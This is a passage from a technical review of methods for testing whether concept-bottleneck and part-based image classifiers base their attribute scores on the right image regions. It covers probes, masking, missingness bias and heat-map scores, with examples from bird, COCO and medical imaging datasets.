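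Experiments by Shi and colleagues support the view that self-attention causes much of the mixing, although they studied objects and backgrounds instead of parts. They measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object. In a small vision transformer with ordinary attention, this happened in 50.1% of images. Restricting attention in every layer to small windows raised the figure to 59.8%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. In a larger transformer, adding register tokens, which give a network extra places to store information about the whole image, did not raise the figure, which was 42.7% without them and 41.5% with them.

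### Findings with no fixed part

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a known part. Many medical findings don't, since a fracture, for example, can be in any bone. For such cases, Aniraj and colleagues use the most predictive part overlap (MPPO). For each X-ray that shows a finding, they take the part whose classifier gives the finding the highest raw score and check whether that part overlaps the area a radiologist has outlined:

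MPPO(*a*) = |{*s* in *S* : *M*(*s*) ∩ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅}| / |*S*|

*S* is the set of X-rays that show finding *a*, *M*(*s*) is the mask of the highest-scoring part in X-ray *s*, and *G*(*s*) is the radiologist's outline. If the mask and the outline overlap in 60 of 100 X-rays, MPPO is 0.60. The overall score is the mean over all findings.

They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays whose labels, taken from written reports, name the findings but not their locations. The outlines come from another dataset, CheXlocalize. According to Stanford AIMI, which publishes it, two radiologists marked ten findings on 234 validation and 668 test X-rays.

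For RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, early masking raised the average from 0.53 to 0.62:

| Finding | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Lung opacity | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
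| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Lung lesion | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Early masking made almost no difference for atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum, and lowered the score for lung lesions. With the general-purpose DINOv2, it lowered the scores for lung lesions, lung opacity and pleural effusion. With DINOv3, it lowered only the score for edema.

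Some of these changes may depend on very few X-rays. The pneumothorax scores of all three backbones are multiples of 0.1, as would happen if about ten X-rays showed the finding. All the lung lesion scores are 0.36 or 0.43, which fits 5 and 6 out of 14, so the fall could come from a single X-ray. Pneumothorax accounts for more than half of RAD-DINO's average gain. Without it, the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.59.

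MPPO is also lenient, because a single shared pixel counts as an overlap. Large parts and widespread findings will often overlap by chance. Because each part has its own classifier, a part whose classifier tends to give higher raw scores will rank first more often regardless of the evidence.

A low MPPO can have causes other than leakage between parts. Even with early masking, the highest-scoring part missed the outlined area in 38% of cases on average. In those cases, the score came from pixels outside the finding, perhaps from something that often accompanies it, such as a chest drain.

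### Information that bypasses the attribute scores

The benchmark tests whole vectors, but a user of a concept model usually sees only one score per attribute. In a CEM, each attribute also has a vector, which the species classifier uses directly. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much species information these vectors contain beyond the scores. This extra information is leakage in the sense that it goes beyond the named content, and it may come from any part of the image.

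They trained linear probes to predict the species from three inputs: the scores, the scores rounded to yes or no, and, for the CEM, the vectors. They then calculated three differences in accuracy:

- **Bypass gap:** the model's own accuracy minus that of the probe on the scores. A positive gap suggests that the model uses information that is not in the scores.
- **Encoding gap:** the accuracy of the probe on the scores minus that of the probe on the rounded scores. It estimates how much species information lies in the exact values.
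- **Embedding gap:** the accuracy of the probe on the vectors minus that of the probe on the scores. It estimates how much species information is in the vectors but not in the scores.

The table gives averages over three training runs, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
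|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Instance-level | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

A weak probe could create a bypass gap on its own by failing to recover information that the scores contain. To check this, Saralajew and colleagues compared the probe on the CEM's vectors with the CEM itself. The probe was slightly more accurate with instance-level labels (68.6% against 67.5%) and slightly less accurate with class-level labels (75.0% against 76.9%). The fitting procedure therefore recovers nearly everything the CEM uses.

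The check can miss species information in the scores that only a nonlinear classifier could extract. A different experiment makes such information less likely for class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's scores and chose the species whose attribute labels differed from them in the fewest places. This got 70.5% of the images right, close to the linear probe's 69.5% on rounded scores but below the CEM's own accuracy.

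The CBM's species classifier receives only the scores, so a bypass cannot explain its gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Some of the CEM's 7.2-point gap may also have another cause. Saralajew and colleagues note that the CBM and CEM gaps are not directly comparable, because the classifier was trained with the rest of the network and the probe afterwards. The embedding gap is better evidence because both of its probes were trained after the network.

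A large encoding gap is not necessarily a fault, because rounding also removes legitimate detail, such as the shade of a brown wing. With class-level labels, the gap is close to zero because the yes-or-no attributes already identify the species.

In one case, the most constrained BagNet model with class-level labels, rounding raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding cannot add information, so a probe's accuracy measures only what that kind of probe can extract from the available training images.

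### Present but not necessarily used

A "black head" score may not depend on wing information that a probe can recover from the head vector *v*. If the score is *w* · *v* and the probe recovers the wing's colour along the direction *u*, then moving *v* a distance *t* along *u* changes the score by *t*(*w* · *u*). This change is zero when *w* and *u* are at right angles.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method from research on language models that tests whether a model uses a property that a linear probe can predict. Researchers repeatedly remove the directions that let the probe predict the property, then check how the model's behaviour changes. In the original experiments, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with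 the property's importance to the task.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing internal features that both the probe and the model used changed the output much more often than removing features that only the probe used. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process text and images. Probes worked well on both, but changing activations along the probe's direction had the intended effect in only one.

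*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that the network does not use. Adding a penalty, with its strength chosen by how well changes along the probe's direction affected the output, mostly led to directions that the network did use. The most accurate probe may therefore not give the right direction for removing wing information from a head vector.

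*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tested removal on images. A linear classifier could recover both the type of bird and the background from frozen features for the Waterbirds dataset. An ordinary classifier on the ResNet-50 features reached 60.2% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Darbinyan and colleagues then trained a linear network to divide the features into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier that used only the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7%, which suggests that the ordinary classifier had relied on the background. However, the linear network was trained on a balanced version of the data, which may account for some of the improvement.

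They also tried keeping only the units that responded most to the bird's pixels. This helped with the ResNet-50 but not with DINOv2, a vision transformer, probably because most of its units respond to both bird and background. Assigning individual DINOv2 units to segments would be difficult for the same reason.

Probes on CUB need one more control, because a head feature may predict wing attributes by identifying the species. A tester could give each species a random yes-or-no label and train a probe to predict it from the head feature. If the probe succeeds on new photographs of the same species, the feature carries enough information about species to predict any class-level attribute. The idea comes from control tasks in language research, in which each word gets a random label.

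### Attention maps over late-masked features

Because the specificity scores are low, an attention map over late-masked features is a poor guide to where the evidence came from. Ramachandram's model, for example, uses such features from DINOv3, so its attention map can highlight the throat even when the throat-colour score depends on information from the rest of the head.

The probes alone do not show that a classifier uses information about other segments. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested this for classifiers with part-based explanations by running each explained region through the trained vision transformer without any patches from the rest of the image. Accuracy on CUB fell from 88.8% to 55.9% for PDiscoFormer, from 82.9% to 42.6% for ProtoPNet, and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT.

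Part of this loss may be because the networks had never processed isolated parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on isolated parts, PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1% but ProtoPNet reached only 54.3%. PDiscoFormer's parts therefore contain nearly enough information to identify the species on their own, although the original model depended on features that mixed information from different parts.

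A more direct test removed the pixels of one part and measured how much evidence the model still credited to that part:

retained evidence = Σ |*e*(image without the part)| / Σ |*e*(original image)|

Here *e* is the evidence for the part, and the sums run over all the parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part's pixels with the image's mean colour, the five part- and prototype-based models retained 66% to 86% of the evidence. In an explanation from such a model, a wing could keep most of its original evidence after its pixels had been replaced.

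The ratio compares only the size of the evidence, so a score that is never close to zero can produce a high value without leakage. The best comparison is between two versions of the researchers' own model with the same parts. The version with full attention retained 86.0%, while the version with isolated parts retained 5.9%, which could come only from the plain-coloured patch and its outline.

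## Hiding or perturbing a segment and measuring the feature's response

Hiding part of a photograph tests whether a score depends on that part, which a probe cannot show. If a "black wing" score is grounded, it should change when a tester covers the wing and stay the same when the tester covers the head. In the earlier notation, the tester compares *f*(*s*, *r*) with *f*(∅, *r*) and with *f*(*s*, ∅), where ∅ is a filling such as plain grey. As in the swap test, both comparisons are needed, because a score that changes with any disturbance would pass the first.

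Hiding a segment is easier than swapping it because it needs no second bird in a matching pose. However, whatever fills the hidden area adds new content to the image. The network may respond to a wing-shaped patch of grey rather than to the absence of the wing.

### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues propose three measures that differ in how they change the image. In each, *g*(*x*)ⱼ is the predicted probability of concept *j* in image *x*, *L*ⱼ(*x*) is the local region of that concept, and *k* is the number of concepts. All values lie between 0 and 1.

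Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that a tester can cause without altering the local region:

leakage = (1/*k*) Σⱼ max |*g*(*x*′)ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|, over all images *x*′ that match *x* inside *L*ⱼ(*x*)

Despite its name, this metric measures how a score responds, not what information a feature contains. Raman and colleagues search for the worst *x*′ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the segment in the direction that moves the score most. A high value proves that the score depends on those pixels. Because the search can miss the true maximum, a low value doesn't prove that the score is local.

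Locality intervention considers only real images from the dataset that have the same true value *c*ⱼ for the concept:

intervention = (1/*k*) Σⱼ max |*g*(*x*′)ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|, over all *x*′ in the dataset with *c*ⱼ(*x*′) = *c*ⱼ(*x*)

Locality masking compares hiding the concept's own region with hiding the region of another concept:

relevant masking = (1/*k*) Σⱼ |*g*(*M*(*x*, *j*))ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|

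irrelevant masking = (1/*k*) Σⱼ (1/|*S*ⱼ|) Σ₍ᵢ ᵢₙ ₛⱼ₎ |*g*(*M*(*x*, *i*))ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|

*M*(*x*, *i*) is the image with the region of concept *i* filled with a constant colour, and *S*ⱼ is the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap concept *j*'s region. Relevant masking should be high and irrelevant masking should be low.

### The same label is not the same segment

Locality intervention avoids unnatural images, but its formula holds only the label fixed. Two birds labelled "black wing" can differ in the pose, lighting and pattern of the wing as well as in the head. Suppose a strictly local wing score is 0.95 for a black wing in sunlight and 0.60 for one in shade. The measure then records a change of 0.35, although nothing outside the wing affects the score. With class-level labels, one of the two photographs may not show the wing at all. The measure also takes the maximum over the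 dataset, so a single odd photograph can determine the result.

The problem is smaller for the artificial images of triangles and squares, because a triangle looks much the same in every image. Raman and colleagues measured an intervention value of 0.06 after training on half of the possible combinations of shapes, and 0.14 after training on half of the combinations in CUB and COCO. Some of the difference may come from variation inside the segments. To hold a segment fixed in real photographs, a tester has to keep its pixels and replace the rest of the image, as in the swap test.

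### Independent shapes and conflicting verdicts

The shapes in the artificial images are independent, but every network that Raman and colleagues trained on them had a leakage of at least 0.4. The networks had three to seven layers, and those with seven exceeded 0.9 on every version of the dataset. One version has a single shape per image, so the score there reflected changes in the background.

Extreme changes to the image don't fully explain this. When Raman and colleagues penalised the search for moving far from the original image, leakage fell, but they still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1. Changes to training helped little. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered leakage to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. Training on deliberately altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

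Masking produces very different results for the seven-layer network. The table shows these results alongside those of newer models. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and the label-free CBM learns its concepts without concept labels.

| Images | Model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
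| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A leakage of 1.000 means that some change outside the shape can completely reverse the CBM's answer. Covering another shape moved the score by only 0.052, while covering the shape itself moved it by 0.500. A change of 0.500 is about ideal, because a triangle and a square are equally likely behind the cover, so a confident score should move to 0.5. However, a network that always answers "triangle" for a covered position would also show an average change of 0.5. The network is far from strictly local, but it mostly ignores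 an ordinary change elsewhere in the image.

The choice of measure reverses the ranking. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly because they leak less on the shapes. But both do much worse than the CBM on irrelevant masking, since covering the wrong shape moved their scores almost as much as covering the right one. This comparison needs caution because Raman and colleagues write in the table's caption that they did not evaluate masking on the shapes, although the table gives these values.

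### Covering parts of birds and objects in scenes

On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out each part's region, out to a distance of 30% of the image's width. Covering a concept's own part moved the CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, and covering a different part moved them by 0.107. On COCO, covering a concept's own object moved the scores by 0.144, and covering a different object moved them by 0.095, about two-thirds as much.

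The two CUB values suggest failure because they are almost equal, not because they are small. Even a perfectly grounded model could have small values, since most attributes are absent from most birds and a score already near 0 can't fall when the part disappears. If 20% of the attributes were present and such a model gave every covered attribute a score of 0, relevant masking would be only 0.20.

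Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers a tail's colour from the body or head. To check that their masks were large enough, they varied the size of the tail mask and looked only at tail attributes with a predicted probability of at least 75%. Even the largest mask didn't change these predictions much. They suggest that the model may infer tail colour this way because some photographs hide the tail.

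But black is a poor fill for testing colour attributes. Covering a white wing with black may raise its "black wing" score, which the formula counts as a response because it treats rises and falls alike, and covering a black wing may leave the score unchanged even if the model relies only on the wing. Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test using the average colour of the training images instead and again found no clear difference between right and wrong parts, so black alone does not explain the result.

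ProbCBM has the lowest irrelevant masking on CUB, at 0.007, but its relevant masking is only 0.008. A tester who masked only irrelevant parts would have judged it the most local model in the table. Saralajew and colleagues interpret such results as insensitivity to the concept's region. They also cite an experiment in which deleting a concept's region left 87–90% of the concept's score in label-free CBMs.

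### Part occlusion in the CUB audit

In their own test, part occlusion, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that an attribute describes and measured how far the attribute's score dropped. They tested only attributes that were present, so every score could fall. As controls, they blurred a random region and an unrelated part. They applied the test to a CEM and to the audit's most constrained BagNet model, both with class-level labels.

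The table gives the average drops. The paper reports the drop for the right part and its difference from each control. Subtracting each difference from the right part's drop gives the two control columns.

| Model | Right part blurred | Random region blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Class prediction changed after blurring the right part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained BagNet model | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |
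| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |

Blurring the right part lowered the constrained model's score by 0.355 more than blurring a random region did, but by only 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part. Random regions are therefore too easy a control for this model, since some may cover little of the bird or nothing distinctive on it.

The CEM's scores fell by 0.017 more when the right part was blurred than when a random region was, and by only 0.003 more than when an unrelated part was. But its class prediction changed in 19.4% of cases. A CEM's classifier uses the concept vectors, which can change even when the scores barely do, so a user who looked only at the scores would not learn why the species prediction had changed. The result doesn't show that the missing part caused all of these changes, because Saralajew and colleagues don't report how often a random blur changes the class.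 The 29.1% for the constrained model is even harder to interpret because they never trained its class layer.

The 13-fold difference between the raw drops (0.437 for the constrained model and 0.034 for the CEM) doesn't measure relative sensitivity, because the constrained model's scores are cosines between −1 and 1, while the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1. Probabilities also flatten near the ends of their range. If a raw score falls from 5 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953, yet that drop of 0.040 is larger than the CEM's average. The models also have different backbones, only the constrained one receives images cropped around the bird, and the averages cover different sets of image–attribute pairs (69,228 and 25,994). Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare each model only with itself under different masks. Flattening affects those comparisons too, but it applies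 to both the right part and the controls.

The drop also varied widely between parts, around the average of 0.437. Blurring the head lowered the constrained model's scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered them by only 0.135. Saralajew and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model uses the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. A breakdown showing how far wing scores fall when the head is blurred would be more direct evidence, because the 0.135 shows only that scores for the other parts respond weakly to blurring those parts.

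The blur could explain part of that weak response. A blurred black wing loses its feather pattern but stays black, so even a grounded colour score might stay high. This can't be the whole explanation, because many head attributes are also colours and blurring the head had a large effect.

### The bias that masking introduces

If a network has never processed images with missing regions, a missing region may itself affect the network's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches 16 pixels wide in ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each image covered, the predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, whether they covered the most important patches first, the least important first or patches in random order. Once they had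 covered a quarter of the image, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original class.

Patches can be removed more cleanly from a vision transformer's input, because its layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches and left the others with their original position codes. Most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same, and those that changed usually moved to a related class. The transformer was also less biased than the ResNet when they blacked out pixels instead, so part of the improvement came from the architecture.

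One of their experiments resembles a test of assigned features. They removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether each model still reported the same other objects. The transformer, which had the people's tokens deleted, was more consistent than the ResNet, which had the people covered with black patches. So if the ResNet's "dog" score changes when the owner is covered, the score may depend on the owner, or the black patch may simply have disturbed it.

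The bias also matters in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Following earlier work, they measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without random masking:

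bias = Σ *p*′(*c*) ln(*p*′(*c*) / *p*(*c*))

The sum runs over the classes, where *p*(*c*) is the share of normal images that the model assigns to class *c* and *p*′(*c*) is the share of masked images. If a model classifies half of the normal scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. The measure misses errors that cancel out between classes. It can also count a reasonable response as bias, for example when a mask covers the tumour.

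Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without changing the network. They multiply its outputs *z* by a matrix *W* and add a vector *b*, choosing both so that the corrected outputs for masked images give the class the network predicts for the originals. This often matched or beat retraining the network, though retraining was best on the brain scans.

For assigned features, the correction could hide the effect the tester wants to measure, because it learns to restore the original answer even when the mask covers the evidence for it. Since *W* can mix outputs, a corrected "black wing" score could also take information from the "black head" score. A diagonal *W*, which Sridhar and colleagues suggest for models with many classes, would prevent the mixing. Fitting it only on masks that leave the feature's own segment visible would keep it from learning to restore the score when that segment is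 hidden.

### Choosing a filling and a control mask

Jain and colleagues found that filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, or with random colours, gave the ResNet much the same bias as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images blurred all over. The choice of colour can also change the conclusion. When they used eight different colours to estimate which regions mattered most to the ResNet, the results agreed hardly better than random choices of regions would.

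Each filling has its own weakness for a test of segments:

| Filling | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Black or another plain colour | May look like the named content, such as a black wing, and may suggest unrelated classes |
| Average colour of the dataset | Causes a similar bias and may look like a grey or brown part |
| Blur | Keeps the approximate colour of the segment |
| Content from an inpainting model | May add errors of its own or restore the hidden content from its surroundings |
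| Deleted tokens | Works only in transformers, follows the patch grid and still reveals the outline |

When an inpainting model replaces the wing of a black-headed bird, it will often paint another black wing, so the "black wing" score will stay high even if it depends only on the wing. Using several fill methods makes such errors easier to notice, because the methods don't all have the same weakness.

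A control mask shows how much of a response comes from masking itself, but only if it disturbs the image as much as the real mask does, and matching the masked area does not guarantee this. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) masked random parts of CUB photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. With half the pixels masked, accuracy was 71.0% when the masked pixels were scattered across the image and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. With 90% masked, accuracy was 62.0% and 5.3%, respectively.

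A control for the wing should therefore be a single region with the wing's area and outline, filled in the same way and placed on the bird. It can be made by moving the wing's mask to another part of the body. The audit's results suggest also using the masks of other named parts, since these can have a much larger effect than random regions.

### Retraining on masked images

Retraining the network on masked images brings such images into its training distribution. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, covering unimportant patches changed its predictions much less often. Retraining made little difference for the transformer with deleted tokens.

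A stricter version, remove-and-retrain, hides the same kind of content in every training and test image, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Applied to wings, it tests how well the rest of the photograph predicts wing colour, not what the original feature used. In the invented collection where 95% of the birds have matching wings and heads, a network retrained without wings could reach 95% accuracy from the heads, even if the original feature had depended only on the wing. Jain and colleagues note more generally that findings about a retrained network may not hold for the original.

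The retrained network can also learn from the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information with an identity:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *C* is the label, *x*′ the masked image and *M* the mask. The tester wants the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the last term offsets it only to the extent that the mask is hard to work out from the image. If the filling makes the hidden pixels unmistakable, the last term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

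Their example is a task in which the label is the side an object is on, left or right. If the mask covers the object, the mask's position reveals the label. Similarly, a black patch with a wing's exact outline hides the wing's colour but not its shape. Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to detect by filling each hidden pixel with a noisy mixture of its neighbours. A tester can also cover the whole rectangle around the segment, which hides the segment's outline but not its size or position.

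### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

Medical images are a useful case because doctors know which region should matter. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to recognise five findings in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They made five versions of the data: full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, images without a rectangle around the lungs, and images with only that rectangle. They measured performance by AUC, where chance is 0.5.

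Networks trained and tested on images without the whole rectangle still did well. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A classifier that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image gave the networks more information than these three facts. Because Sourget and colleagues trained these networks on masked images, the result shows what information is available outside the lungs.

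To test whether the networks trained on full images used the lungs, they gave those networks masked images. For every finding, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. As the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs, performance for most findings fell sharply only when the mask covered most of the image. Missingness bias could contribute to the first result, because an image with only the lungs is mostly black and differs more from the training images, but it can't explain why the networks stayed so accurate without the lungs.

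Some of the remaining evidence may be legitimate. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from the heart itself, which stays visible when only the lungs are removed. Fluid around the lungs can also extend beyond the mask. The masks also miss some of the lungs. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) finds that standard masks leave out significant areas of lung, and cites an earlier study in which other chest structures obscured an average of 26.4% of lung volume. Removing the rectangle takes out the heart and much of this hidden lung, though some lung tissue may also lie below the rectangle's lower edge.

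Sourget and colleagues showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience to test whether a person could use what remained visible. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident identified two. One was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the networks relied mostly on evidence that a doctor would not use.

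The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs of the retina, and trained and tested a separate network on each version of the images. The AUC was 0.68 with full images, 0.78 with only the disc, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed, so the networks seemed to rely on the disc.

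They then enlarged the masks for only the healthy eyes or only the diseased ones. For the network trained without discs, larger masks on the diseased eyes raised the AUC, although they hid more of the image. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised it to 1.0. Both networks apparently treated a large disc, or a large hole in its place, as a sign of glaucoma. Doctors instead look at the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the size of the disc. Enlarging a mask that keeps the disc also reveals some tissue around it, which may partly explain the second result but can't explain the first. A network can therefore respond strongly when the right segment is removed and still be using the wrong property of it.

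## Checking where in the image a feature is active

A location map leaves the photograph unchanged, unlike masking or swapping. The tester records how strongly each position contributes to a feature, enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image and checks whether the area with the highest values lies on the segment. For a "black wing" score, the map should peak on the wing.

### Scoring a map against a segment

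In an invented example, a heat map has 16 positions. The four on the wing have heat 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the three on the head have 4, 4 and 3. Of the other nine, one has heat 1 and the rest have 0. The image is 224 pixels wide, and the hottest position is 40 pixels from the wing's keypoint. The table applies five common scores to this map. *S* is the set of positions in the segment, *T* is the set of positions with heat of at least 3, *n* counts positions, and *Aₚ* is the heat at position *p*.

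| Score | Formula for one image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (intersection over union) | *n*(*T* ∩ *S*) / *n*(*T* ∪ *S*) | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Pointing game | 1 if the hottest position is in *S*, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Energy-based pointing game | Σ₍ₚ ᵢₙ ₛ₎ *Aₚ* / Σₚ *Aₚ* | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Share of heat outside the mask | 1 − the energy-based score | 0.60 |
| Percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) | 1 if *d*/*L* < α, otherwise 0 | 40/224 = 0.18, so 0 at α = 0.15 |

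In the last row, *d* is the distance from the position where the feature is most active to the keypoint, *L* is a reference length (here the image width) and α is the tolerance. The tester averages each score over many images.

The same map passes the pointing game and fails on PCK, and most of its heat is outside the wing. Overlap also depends on the threshold. If *T* includes every position with heat of at least 1, the overlap rises from 0.14 to 0.38. The energy-based score needs no threshold, but it tends to be higher for larger segments. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 0.25 here, because the wing covers a quarter of the grid.

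### Exact and approximate maps

Each attribute score in the audit's BagNet model comes from a single position in the grid. The window for column *v* is centred 16 + 8*v* pixels from the left edge of the image, and the same formula gives the centre's distance from the top for each row. A peak in column 10 therefore depends only on pixel columns 80 to 112.

Tomczyk and colleagues made exact tracing possible in a vision transformer by isolating the parts of the bird from each other. The score for a class is a sum of terms, one for each part and one for each connected pair of parts. Part *k* contributes

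*s* *wₖ* (cos(*fₖ*, *Pₖ*) − 1)

where *fₖ* is the part's feature vector, *Pₖ* is the class's learned example of that part, *wₖ* is the part's share of the object's area and *s* is a learned scale. For a given division of the bird into parts, each term depends only on the patches it is credited to.

A map of an ordinary deep network is less exact. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, gives position *i* the heat

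*hᵢ* = Σ_d *g_d* *zᵢ,_d*

where *zᵢ,_d* is entry *d* of the feature vector at that position, and *g_d* is the gradient of the score with respect to that entry, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the heat usually approximates what each position contributed.

The approximation is exact in a CBM that averages the grid and applies a linear layer, because the gradient is the same at every position. Before negative values are removed, the heatmap's values add up to the score, apart from constants. But they divide the score between grid positions, not pixels. If the vector over the wing also contains information about the head's colour, as often happens with late masking, the map shows the head's contribution on the wing.

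### The audit's keypoint test

Saralajew and colleagues used exact tracing to locate where the scores of their most constrained model peaked. They trained one version on class-level labels and one on instance-level labels, using keypoints for neither. They then compared each peak with the CUB keypoint for the attribute's body part, using PCK with a tolerance of 0.15. They describe the distance as a fraction of the bounding box's diagonal, but their formula divides it by 224, the image width, which matches their stated limit of about 34 pixels.

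| Body region | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The 80% is weaker evidence for the head attributes than it looks, because a model whose scores all peaked on the head would do well on them even if it couldn't tell one part from another. Across all regions, the class-level model was right 42% of the time and the instance-level model 48%, a much smaller difference than for body attributes.

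A stricter test used pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. It checked whether each attribute's score peaked closer to its own part than to the other. The class-level model passed in 51.9% of cases and the instance-level model in 56.9%, compared with 50% by chance. A model whose scores always peaked at the head would also pass about 50% of the time, because it would be right for the throat and wrong for the belly.

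A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than random placement. The test may be too strict for large parts, since a window well inside a long wing can be more than 34 pixels from the wing's keypoint. But that affects both versions, so it can't easily explain why better labels raised the result for wings from 21% to 39%.

A miss does not show where the peak was instead. The evidence that it was often on the head comes from Saralajew and colleagues' blurring test and from the highest-scoring patches, which they display for a few attributes. They counted an attribute only if it was present and correctly predicted, its keypoint was visible, and the annotator was fairly certain, so the results don't cover cases where the model predicted an attribute that wasn't there.

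### Earlier measurements on standard CBMs

The audit's test builds on a benchmark from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with a concept bottleneck model that gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a bird. The map for this attribute peaked on the bird's underside, and removing the head lowered the probability only to 82.7%.

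To measure such errors across CUB, they drew a box 90 pixels wide and high around the peak of each map and checked whether it contained the annotated part. Their trustworthiness score is the share of successes, averaged first over the images that show an attribute and then over attributes:

score = (1/*C*) Σ_c (1/*N_c*) Σₓ 1[the part for attribute *c* lies inside the box in image *x*]

*C* is the number of attributes and *N_c* the number of images with attribute *c*. The table gives the range of scores for five convolutional networks and three vision transformers. A post-hoc CBM is built from an already trained network.

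| Model | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
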